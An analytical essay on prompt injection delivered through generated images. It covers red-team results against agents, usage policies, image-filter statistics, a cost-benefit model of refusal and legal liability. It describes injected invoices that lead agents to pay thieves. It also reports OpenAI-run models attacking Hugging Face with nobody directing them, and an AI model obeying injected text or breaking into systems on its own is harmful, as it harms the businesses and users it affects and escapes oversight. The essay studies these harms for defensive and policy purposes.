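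People also skip checks. The GhostCommit researchers examined 6,480 proposed changes to 300 very active public software projects, and Hyrax reports that 73% went into the main version without meaningful scrutiny from a person or a program. People may take more care when approving payments than when reviewing code. But some agents start work when an email arrives, with nobody present. For these, confirmation only helps if the product holds the action until someone approves or rejects it.

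### Limiting the damage

David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone can completely remove the underlying flaw. OpenAI called resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem" in November 2025, and a month later it acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The test results show that companies can make injection much harder, which is compatible with David C's view that they can't rule it out. No attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, even if future attacks are of exactly the same kind. Future attackers will also try other things. In coding, the stronger automated attacker defeated Opus 5 on most attempts, and with screening on, it still succeeded at least once in each of the 40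 scenarios.

A flaw that nobody can remove need not cause a large loss if the agent has little power to do harm. If the agent must handle money, C could build limits into the payment system, outside the model, so that no instruction to the model can change them. Suppose the agent can pay only suppliers that a staff member has already approved, and can spend at most $2,000 a day without a second approval. An injection might still cause a wrong payment, but it could not send $100,000 to a stranger overnight.

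These limits are harder to design for information. Software can cap the size of a payment, but a single leaked password or customer list may do all the damage at once. The safest course is to keep such material away from any agent that reads messages from strangers, but an agent often needs some private information to be useful. C and D therefore have to accept some risk or give up some of the agent's usefulness.

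These limits also work without Company A's help. A payment cap protects D equally whether the image came from a commercial generator, a model on the attacker's own computer or ordinary drawing software.

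## Should a generator refuse to make such content?

A generator should refuse when the request shows that the customer wants to hijack someone else's agent. The case for screening every image for possible injections is much weaker, because the screen could easily block thousands of harmless images for each malicious one, and many attackers could make the same picture without the generator.

### Current rules

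AI companies list the uses they forbid in acceptable use policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make these policies binding by including them in their terms of service or in the copyright licences for their models. So if Company A's policy forbids what the attacker is doing, A can refuse the request and close the account.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, prohibit using its services for "compromise, or breach of another's system". They also prohibit fraud and scams. The attacker in the running example breaks both rules, although the policies do not mention prompt injection by name.

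Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits gaining unauthorised access to systems, whether by technical attack or by tricking people, and it prohibits behaviour that gets around "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". The rule about other platforms fits an attack on another company's agent quite well. The policy's ban on prompt injection covers only attempts to bypass the safeguards in Anthropic's own products, and its only other mention of prompt injection is a warning to customers who connect Claude to machinery. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

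One of Anthropic's rules covers content written for other companies' AI systems. It forbids seeding the sources AI systems draw on with material that misrepresents its origin, for example by setting up a network of supposedly independent websites that all repeat the same claim. The rule seems meant to protect people who ask chatbots questions, and it doesn't clearly cover an injection that makes an agent pay a thief. But it shows that a company can write a rule about harm done through another company's model.

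Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids customers from compromising "the security of others' or Google's services", including by generating content that facilitates phishing, malware or the circumvention of safety filters. A separate help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists prompt injection among the misuse Google looks for, but only in connection with Google's own services. Google's general terms of service, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, also ban prompt injection against Google's systems, except in its testing programmes.

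All three companies forbid attacks on other people's systems, but Anthropic and Google ban prompt injection by name only to protect themselves. The lack of a named ban on prompt injection against others probably makes little difference to A's right to act, since the general bans on fraud and hacking already cover the attacker. It may matter more for detection, because a company is less likely to test its filters on something its rules don't mention.

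Companies that release open-weight image models publish rules too. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) covers what people put into its FLUX models, what they create with them and what the models do on their behalf. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also applies to people who run its model weights on their own machines. The developer has no chance to refuse those people's requests, but it might be able to enforce its licence afterwards if it learns of a violation.

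### What OpenAI's image filters check

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at three stages. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before image generation begins. A second model then examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, which helps it catch a malicious edit of an innocent photograph. The second model also inspects the finished image, and if the image breaks the rules, the customer never sees it.

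OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts that it had written to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image and the filters blocked another 21.9%. In the remaining 1.09%, the customer would have received an unsafe image. The figure for the other model, Flare, was 1.41%. Both are lower than the previous version's 1.64%, but neither difference is statistically significant. Because the test used only hostile prompts, these figures don't show how often ordinary customers would receive unsafe images.

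The prompts covered sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse and wrongdoing. A mixed category included religious figures, compromising depictions of real people and jailbreak attempts. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its own safeguards, so these were presumably attacks on OpenAI's generator. No listed category covers content aimed at other AI systems. Some of the wrongdoing prompts may have asked for such content, but OpenAI does not mention any.

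OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card for Images 2.6, which came out in November, so the categories in the 2.5 card may no longer be current.

The results by category give some idea of how a test on injections might go. A rough catch rate is the share of prompts that the filters blocked divided by the share they blocked or missed. For Sunburst, this was about 99% for sexual content but only 78% for wrongdoing, the lowest of the nine categories. A filter can recognise nudity from the picture alone, but a picture of an invoice is only wrongful if someone plans to cheat with it, and injections are more like the invoice. The 78% is uncertain, because OpenAI warns that sample sizes varied between categories, which affects the precision of the results.

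OpenAI did test its image models' own hacking abilities. It took existing hacking tests for its language models and had the image models write their answers inside a picture. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high risk. In April, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) had reported no evidence of a meaningful hacking risk, on the grounds that image models cannot create and execute code in a way that would scale up attacks. This reasoning leaves out cross-vendor harm, in which another company's agent takes the action, so the image doesn't have to execute anything. However, OpenAI designed these assessments for severe harms, and the theft of $100,000 from one business would probably not count as one.

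OpenAI tests its language models for prompt injection. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on it under robustness, where the concern is that an attacker might hijack OpenAI's model. The Images 2.5 card has no equivalent section on whether OpenAI's generator could help hijack someone else's model.

### The argument for refusal

The argument that A should refuse has three premises:

1. A can foresee that images containing injections will harm businesses like D.
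2. A sees the request while there is still time to prevent the harm.
3. Refusing costs A and its customers very little.

If these are all true, A exposes D to a large loss by making the image, to avoid a small inconvenience. The argument also assumes that refusing would make a difference, which depends on the generator's added capability, meaning what it lets an attacker do that ordinary software doesn't.

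### Can the company foresee the harm?

A can certainly foresee harm of this general kind, since both the UK government and OpenAI have publicly warned about prompt injection.

Foreseeing harm from a particular request is much harder, because text that would hijack an agent is often harmless out of context. Suppose a customer wants a picture of a letter that asks an accounts department to update a supplier's bank details. The picture might be for a fraud, for a staff training course about fraud, or for a supplier that really has changed banks. Even a careful human reviewer who saw the finished image might not be able to tell which. Grok's reply in the Bankr theft was just as harmless on its own.

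Acceptable use policies restrict both the types of content customers may generate and the areas in which they may use a model. Gore is a type of content, so a filter can detect it in the picture. Whether an injection violates the policy depends mainly on how it is used, which happens later, on a system that A can't see.

If the customer says that the picture is meant to take over a company's AI assistant, or the conversation leaves no other reasonable explanation, A knows enough to deserve blame for making it. In the more usual case, where A receives an ordinary-looking request for a document, it is hard to see what A did wrong.

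### Would refusing make a difference?

The company that runs a hosted generator sees every request, but a request may not include the harmful part. An attacker can ask the generator for a harmless picture and add the text later with ordinary software, or not use a generator at all. An attacker who uses open models on a private computer, as the Oxford team's method allows, doesn't have to ask any company.

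The generator therefore adds almost no capability when an image only has to display some words. It probably adds more when the image also has to convince a person, such as an employee who glances at an invoice before the agent handles it, or when the attacker wants many varied documents. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* gave a typical cost of $0.04 to $0.35 per image for ChatGPT Images 2.0, so a thousand different documents would have cost between $40 and $350. A template and ordinary software could produce a thousand documents for less, but they would look more alike.

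A model that helps write the injection may add much more, because the quality of an injection matters a great deal, as the gap between Gray Swan's two automated attackers showed. Gray Swan trained those attackers specially for the job, so the gap doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot could give a criminal nearly as much help. Still, a chatbot that helps someone revise an injection over a long conversation may contribute some skill, whereas an image generator may only be displaying words the attacker has already chosen. The chatbot's company also has more chance to notice the purpose. The case for refusal is therefore stronger for text than for images.

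OpenAI has used a standard similar to added capability to decide what its image generator should refuse. Before releasing Images 2.0, it tried to make the model produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged that a few were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then wrote a biological policy for images and tested its filter on 772 images. It kept the precaution for Images 2.5, although neither of the new models reached its threshold for high biological risk in tests.

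A company could test whether its generator makes injections more effective. It could make one set of images with the generator and another with ordinary software, show both to agents in a closed test environment, and compare how often the agents obey. If they obeyed the generator's images no more often, refusing to make such images would prevent few losses.

A would still have a reason to refuse when it knows what the customer is planning. A locksmith who learns that a customer intends to burgle a house shouldn't cut the key, even if another locksmith across the road would. But this is a reason not to help knowingly, so it doesn't oblige the locksmith to investigate every customer, and it gives A little reason to search billions of pictures for attacks it probably couldn't recognise.

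### Is refusing cheap?

Refusing a single request does almost no harm, especially if the customer is a criminal. The drawback is that a filter would also block some harmless requests by mistake.

Some people have good reasons to want images that contain instructions for AI systems. Security testers use them to find out whether an agent is safe, as GhostCommit did. A photographer might want a notice in a picture telling AI systems not to copy or alter it. The photographer is only protecting their own work, but a filter could easily mistake the notice for an attack because it gives an agent instructions from someone other than its user.

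Most of the people affected would probably be making forms, posters, or screenshots for a manual, all of which are full of instructions to the reader, and would have no interest in AI agents. Neither of OpenAI's image system cards gives a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to estimate how many such images a filter would block. Both cards report how the filters handled hostile prompts, but a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on that test.

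### A rough calculation

The calculation in the table shows why false alarms matter so much. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* reported that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools. Every other input is an assumption.

| Input | Basis | Weekly result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion images a week | Reported by OpenAI | 3 billion images |
| 1 image in 10 million is malicious | Assumption | 300 malicious images |
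| The filter catches 99% of malicious images | Assumption | 297 stopped |
| The filter blocks 0.1% of harmless images | Assumption | About 3 million blocked by mistake |
| Each mistake costs 5 cents | Assumption | $150,000 in costs |
| 1% of the stopped images would each have caused a $20,000 loss | Assumption | $59,400 in losses averted |
| Nine attackers in ten switch to another tool | Assumption | $5,940 in losses averted |

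On these figures, the filter costs about two and a half times what it saves, or about 25 times if nine in ten attackers switch tools. Only about one in 10,000 blocked images would be malicious.

The number of images doesn't affect the comparison. By November, people were making 4 billion a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which would raise the costs and the savings by the same proportion. The filter is worthwhile if

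m × c × p × L × s > f × k

where m is the malicious share of images, c is the share of those that the filter catches, p is the chance that a stopped image would have caused a loss, L is the size of that loss, s is the share of attackers who do not switch tools, f is the false-alarm rate and k is the cost of each false alarm. (Strictly, f applies only to the harmless images, but these are almost all of them.)

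The next table gives the value at which each assumption would make the filter break even if the others stayed the same.

| Assumption | Value used | Break-even if nobody switches | Break-even if nine in ten switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of images | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 4 million | About 1 in 400,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | About 0.04% | About 0.004% |
| Cost of a false alarm | 5 cents | About 2 cents | About 0.2 cents |
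| Chance that a stopped image would have caused a loss | 1% | About 2.5% | About 25% |
| Size of the loss | $20,000 | About $50,500 | About $505,000 |

If nobody switches, fairly small changes reverse the result. In the running example, D loses $100,000. If every loss were that large, the filter would avert $297,000 a week, nearly twice its cost. But if nine in ten attackers switched, it would avert only $29,700.

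The table omits the catch rate because changing it can't reverse the result. Even a perfect filter would avert only $60,000. The assumed 99% is probably too high. The combined filters for Images 2.0 caught 96.1% of violating images in the standard mode and 87.5% in the thinking mode, which adds reasoning and tools such as web search. But at 87.5%, the filter would still avert $52,500, so this error matters much less than a similar one in the false-alarm rate.

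A false alarm could cost much more than 5 cents. That figure is near the bottom of the price range that The Next Web reported, and the price of an image is a poor measure of what a refusal costs. If each false alarm wasted one minute of a customer's time, worth $15 an hour, the cost would be 25 cents per image and $750,000 a week in total. But some customers would just try again and lose hardly any time.

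The 1% chance of a loss depends on whether the attacker uses the image, whether it reaches an agent, whether the agent obeys, and whether the agent has the power to do damage. Sending one image to many businesses could raise the chance far above 1%, while better defences at B and C would lower it. A filter at A is therefore most useful while agents are easy to hijack and have wide permissions, and becomes less useful as the companies that build them improve their defences.

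Nine in ten is a guess at the share of attackers who would switch tools after a refusal, but it doesn't seem too high for images that only need to display words. Although some criminals are lazy and might give up, anyone capable of planning an attack on a company's AI agent can presumably add text to a picture. So a general filter would probably do more harm than good, unless its false-alarm rate was very low or successful attacks became much more common.

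The calculation also adds together effects on different people. False alarms burden A and its customers, while the savings go to businesses like D, which may never have paid A anything. So A might decide not to run a filter that would do more good than harm overall, unless the law made A pay for some of the losses.

### Refusing only on stated intent

A could instead refuse only when the customer states a malicious purpose. This would catch few attackers, because most have no reason to state their purpose, but it would also produce few false alarms. Suppose that 5% of the 300 malicious requests stated such a purpose, and that the rule blocked one harmless image in 10 million. The rule would stop 15 malicious images and block about 300 harmless ones. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would avert $3,000 in losses a week at a cost of $15. If nine in ten of the refused attackers switched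 to another tool, it would still avert $300.

These inputs are also guesses, and the benefit is tiny compared with the number of images. The rule is worth having mainly because its downsides are so small and because A should not knowingly help with an attack.

The test results for Images 2.0 suggest that checking only the request misses many images that break the rules, even when the prompts are designed to be hostile. In standard mode, the request check caught 77.2% of these images and the image check caught 87.3%. In thinking mode, the figures were 47.8% and 76.9%. The finished image may be less informative when the offence is an injection, but A can still use it. A suspicious request and a finished image containing instructions to an AI system are better grounds for refusal together than either is alone.

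If A judges requests by their stated intent and refuses every one that mentions hijacking an agent, it may stop more defenders than attackers. A security researcher is likely to explain that an image is for testing an agent, while a criminal can leave this out or claim to be a researcher. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026, when commercial models refused to help it analyse the break-in on its own systems.

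### Reviewing accounts

A company can't tell much about a customer from one request for a picture of an invoice, but it can tell more if the customer asks for fifty slightly different versions and, in between, asks how AI assistants process attachments. Companies already look for such patterns. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect biological misuse of its image models, and it suspends some accounts when it finds continued misuse. Google may restrict the accounts of people who repeatedly break its rules, and lets them appeal. Anthropic can warn customers or slow, limit or remove their access.

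This approach avoids blocking a harmless picture just because of the words in it. A warning or a temporary limit also does less damage than a ban if A is wrong. But A needs a fairly selective way to choose which accounts to examine. The filter in the calculation would flag roughly 3 million images every week, nearly all of them harmless. If human reviewers spent one minute on each, they would need 50,000 hours a week, the work of about 1,250 full-time staff.

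Account review is also slow. By the time a pattern appears, the attacker may already have a usable image, and closing the account doesn't take it back. The attacker can also open another account. Anthropic forbids spreading malicious activity across accounts or returning under a new one after a ban, but it still has to work out that the accounts belong to the same person. Account review therefore works better against people who develop many injections over weeks than against someone who needs one picture. This makes it more useful against organised criminals, who probably cause more than their share of the losses.

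### Verified access for security testers

A company can refuse suspicious requests from the public and still serve testers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic does not prohibit legal security testing on systems that testers own, operate or have permission to test. If its automated safeguards would block their work, testers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for adjusted access. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" but may grant exceptions to particular partners after considering who they are, what they propose to do and what safeguards they have. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons.

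Verified access would remove much of the harm of refusing requests based on stated intent, since honest testers who explain their purpose could apply for access. It works best for established security firms. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a small business that wants to check its own agent may find the application too slow or not know that the programme exists. Some victims will discover in the middle of an attack that they need access, as Hugging Face did, so a company should also be able to approve urgent requests quickly.

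For a test on D's live agent, A could reasonably ask for evidence of D's permission, since knowing who the tester is does not establish that D has agreed. Requiring every vendor's consent would go too far, because it would let companies prevent unflattering comparisons. The GhostCommit comparison of coding products is useful to buyers, but some of the vendors might have preferred that it not be published. A could accept tests that researchers run on their own accounts with invented data, since these put nobody else's money or information at risk.

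The photographer who wants to tell AI systems not to copy a picture should not have to join a security programme. Nothing in the request suggests an attempt to take over someone's agent, so A can make the image without any special procedure.

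## When is the generator's maker legally liable?

In the running example, Company A would probably not have to pay for Business D's loss, because it received an ordinary-looking request from a customer it had no reason to suspect. It might have to pay if it knew this customer was using its images to steal and kept making them. Most of the relevant court decisions are American and concern social media, internet access, guns or advertising, so applying them to an image generator involves some guesswork.

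D has no contract with A, and it can't treat A's usage policy as a promise to keep fraudsters out. Investors who lost money in a share scam advertised on Facebook and Instagram tried this argument in *Bouck v. Meta*. The judge held that Meta's terms created duties for its users, not for Meta, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. D would have to argue either that A was careless or that A helped the attacker commit fraud.

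### Negligence towards a stranger

People generally have to take care that their own actions don't injure strangers, but they usually have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal. D would therefore stress that A made the image, while A would say that it only failed to stop a thief.

In March 2026, the judge in *Bouck* accepted an argument like D's. The scammers had allegedly used Meta's AI tools to produce text and pictures for their advertisements. If they had, the judge reasoned, Meta had done more than "just sit idle", and the investors did not need to show a special relationship. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot's makers plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks were foreseeable. But unlike D,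 who never used A's generator, the child in that case had used the chatbot.

In lawsuits over shootings by ChatGPT users, OpenAI is disputing whether it owes a duty to strangers. CyberScoop reported that one victim's family alleges the gunman's questions to ChatGPT before the 2025 attack at Florida State University, taken together, gave reason to think he was planning harm. In a suit over the same attack, OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

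If A did owe D a duty, D would still have to show that A was careless. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If filtering every image would cost more than it saved, as the earlier calculation suggests, A would not be careless for leaving the filter out. A would find it much harder to justify serving customers who say they want to hijack an agent.

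D must also show that a refusal would probably have prevented the loss, so it matters legally how much the generator added to what the attacker could already do. If the attacker would have made the same picture with ordinary software, A's carelessness made no difference and the claim fails.

A would also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation between the image and the loss. Another person's crime often does, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If A knowingly makes an image for a thief, it can hardly claim that the theft was unforeseeable. A's argument is stronger if the attacker had to defeat its safeguards. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist with a law degree, points out in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that a developer could blame the harm on the criminal's elaborate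 prompting or retraining of the model.

### The financial-loss rule

D's biggest problem in a negligence claim may be that it lost only money. In many US states, someone who loses money but suffers no injury or property damage generally can't recover the loss from a careless stranger. Courts worry that liability would otherwise have no limit, since one accident can reduce sales at thousands of businesses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 led thousands of residents to move out temporarily, local businesses sued for the income they had lost. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2019.

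The exceptions vary by state. Some courts allow a claim if the defendant had a special relationship with the victim, or could foresee harm to a particular person or small group. A didn't know that D existed, so these exceptions would rarely help D. D might do better to argue that the reason for the rule doesn't apply, because a theft has a definite victim and a definite amount. The *Bouck* investors had also lost only money, and their negligence claim survived Meta's first attempt to have it dismissed.

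The shooting victims don't face this obstacle, so even if they establish that OpenAI owed them a duty, a business that lost money might still have no claim.

The rule is less of a barrier to claims based on fraud, so D might have a better chance if it argued that A helped the attacker.

### Helping someone else commit a wrong

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered whether Facebook, Google and Twitter were liable for an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family had sued, alleging that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the anti-terrorism statute required "knowing and substantial" assistance with the attack itself, and the family mainly alleged a failure to act.

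The court weighed knowledge and assistance on a sliding scale, so a defendant who gave less help needed a guiltier state of mind to be liable. It drew on *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. His partner was liable for the killing although she wasn't there, because she had spent years keeping the accounts and handling the paperwork for his stolen goods.

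A is much more like Twitter than like the burglar's partner, since it offers the same service to everyone and has no stake in the crime. But A makes the image itself and may check both the request and the result, whereas the platforms carried material their users had made and screened very little of it in advance. A's help is therefore more substantial than theirs, though it still knows only that some of its customers are probably criminals.

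In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered the liability of Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, Cox received 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to copy music illegally. It cut off only 32 subscribers for this, although it said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the copying identified. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

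The court overturned the verdict on 25 March 2026. It held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove intent in two ways, by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

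A general-purpose image generator would pass this test easily, unless A advertised it to thieves. But *Cox* is a copyright case, and D's claim would be for helping with fraud under state law. Many states ask whether the defendant knew about the fraud and helped substantially, so knowledge could matter more than it did for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) discusses AI companies only in connection with copyright. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, Mann expects lawyers to use the decision more widely, including in disputes about AI systems that go wrong.

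### Notice of a particular account

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but on the narrower ground that Cox knew which connections people had used but not who had used them. A single connection may serve a family, a café or a university. She compared this with the court's 2025 decision on Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally to drug cartels, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers.

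A might not be able to rely on this reasoning, because it knows which account requested each image, and one person often controls the account. Suppose an earlier victim sends A an image that was used to rob it. A can trace the image to an account in its records but keeps serving that account. If the same customer then makes the image that costs D $100,000, D can argue that A knew the customer was a thief and helped them again.

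A could reply that the court in *Taamneh* found no duty to cut off customers who misuse a communications service. But the court was describing companies that left existing accounts open, whereas A makes something new each time. Sotomayor also noted that courts can infer intent from near-certain knowledge. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, a court can find that the person who supplied the gun meant to help.

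It is less clear whether A "knows" what only its software has detected. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that no employee had seen the scam because its review of advertisements was automated. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not use that choice to plead ignorance. Eric Goldman's blog criticises the judge for taking only a few lines to settle the hard question of when a machine knows something. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think a plaintiff who claims that a platform helped with false advertising would probably need to show more knowledge than a routine review provides.

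If other courts follow the *Bouck* judge, a company that scans its customers' requests and ignores the alerts could be in a worse legal position than one that never scans. That would discourage scanning, which is a good reason to hold a company liable only if a person saw the alert or deliberately avoided seeing it.

The table gives a rough estimate of how D's claim that A helped with the fraud would fare.

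| What A knew before making the image | D's prospects |
|---|---|
| Some customers misuse its images | Very poor |
| A filter had flagged the account, but nobody had looked | Poor in most courts |
| Staff had confirmed that the customer used an earlier image to steal | Reasonable |
| The customer had told staff about the plan to rob D | Good |

The closest real test of notice is the litigation over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a ChatGPT user killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it. Victims and their families are suing OpenAI for negligence and for aiding and abetting the attack. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police,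 according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' claims. It denies that it has the special duty of a psychotherapist, who must act when a patient threatens a specific person. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reported that the judge has ordered the release of the killer's ChatGPT records with most of the redactions removed. If the families win on the duty to warn, closing an account may not always be enough to protect a company like A from liability. But courts may well demand more of a company that learns of a threat to someone's life than of one that learns of a threat to someone's money.

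### Does Section 230 protect generated content?

Even if D could prove its claim, A might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A service that is even partly responsible for creating the information loses this protection, so the dispute is about who creates an AI model's output.

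The argument against Section 230 protection is that the model creates new content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 case that generative AI would probably fall outside the law. In *Bouck*, the scammers supplied the idea for the advertisements, but the judge ruled that the wording Meta's tools allegedly produced was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements.

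However, data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would continue to extend Section 230 as far as possible, and that some already protect algorithms that treat all content alike. Henderson thinks a developer could keep a plausible claim to protection by designing its system to piece together other people's material, as Google does in its search results. A federal court in California also let X keep its protection when X used generative AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). But removing a post is quite different from making a picture, so that ruling would not help A much.

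In the running example, A's liability should depend heavily on who wrote the injection. If the attacker typed the exact words and the generator only displayed them, A can fairly argue that the harmful information came from someone else. That argument is much less convincing if the model composed the words. A's protection would then be strongest where its generator contributed least to the attack, which seems sensible. However, Henderson warns that the more a developer trains a model to follow the developer's own preferences, even preferences about safety, the weaker the developer's claim that the output is someone else's speech.

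The recent trend is against AI companies. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says courts are increasingly reluctant to dismiss generative AI claims early. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases early. For A, the ruling could mean paying for a long lawsuit even if it eventually wins. Congress could settle the matter, but the Senate blocked Senator Josh Hawley's bill to deny AI companies this protection.

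The *Bouck* investors eventually lost. In June, the judge held that their argument about Meta's role in creating the advertisements turned the case into a securities claim, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. D did not buy shares, so that bar would not apply to it. But the March ruling came from a trial court that had assumed the investors' allegations were true, and other judges don't have to follow it.

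### Criminal liability for supplying tools

Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, but a prosecutor would have to prove a guilty state of mind.

Many countries make it a crime to supply hacking tools. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, requires member states to outlaw making or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for certain computer crimes, if the supplier intends someone to use them that way. It exempts authorised security testing. A general-purpose image generator meets neither condition, because A designed it to make pictures and doesn't intend anyone to steal with it.

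Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter. It covers anyone who supplies an article intending it to be used for a computer misuse offence, or believing that it is likely to be. An article can be any program or data in electronic form, so an image file could count. A surely believes that criminals will misuse a few of its billions of images, but not that any particular image is likely to be among them. If A knew that the customer was a thief, it would lose this defence, and prosecutors would have to prove only that A believed an attack was likely, not that it wanted the attack to succeed. They would also have to connect the image to an offence under the Act, such as unauthorised access to a computer. If they couldn't, the Fraud Act 2006 has a separate offence of supplying articles for fraud, but the supplier must intend the article to be used for fraud or know that it was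 designed or adapted for fraud.

American prosecutors would probably have to accuse A of aiding the attacker, which requires an intention to help the crime succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two earlier prosecutions to show what might count as evidence of that intention. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. A jury convicted three Backpage officers. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as any other customer. The government dropped the charges against FedEx four days into the trial.

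A is like FedEx as long as it treats attackers like any other customer. It would start to look like Backpage if it tuned its generator to make better injections or taught customers how to evade its filters. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held liable for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets, but added that the law is the same for every technology. This was a statement of policy, which a later administration could change.

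### When the company runs the model itself

The break-ins of July 2026 raise different legal issues, because OpenAI was running the models that attacked Hugging Face. Alston & Bird (2026) calls the case notable because no malicious person appears to have started the attack and nobody directed it step by step. OpenAI therefore can't blame a criminal customer, and Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI helped someone else carry out the attack.

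The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, quoted alongside Weil in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, agrees that courts are probably not ready to treat an agent like an employee. Tokson describes a debate over whether a company should pay whenever its agent escapes and does damage, or only if the company was careless.

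Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. The company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Many legal definitions of recklessness are less demanding and require only that someone consciously ignored a serious risk. OpenAI's missed warnings might help a prosecutor argue that staff ignored such a risk, but they fall well short of showing that anyone was almost certain of a break-in. They would be much more useful in a negligence claim, where Hugging Face would only have to show that a reasonable company would have taken more care.

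The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets some victims sue, but it requires intentional access. No court has decided how to establish intent when a program causes the intrusion, according to law firm client notes described by Independent Tribune. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* notes that Britain's Computer Misuse Act still applies when software does the hacking, but that criminal offences traditionally depend on what a person knew, intended or recklessly ignored.

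The Ninth Circuit ruled on a related issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. Amazon had won an order barring Perplexity's AI browser, which can shop for its users, from Amazon's website. The appeals court cancelled the order, holding that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains. The court also held that an AI agent is not a person under the statute, and found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for agents, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

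Masnick writes on Techdirt that the ruling makes a person responsible for the access, and that the hard part is identifying that person. For the shopping browser, it was the customer. OpenAI's test had no customer, so OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but nobody there told the models to attack Hugging Face. In the running example, similar reasoning would favour A, because the attacker chose the target and used A's generator as a tool. But the ruling would not protect A from a negligence claim. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant did.

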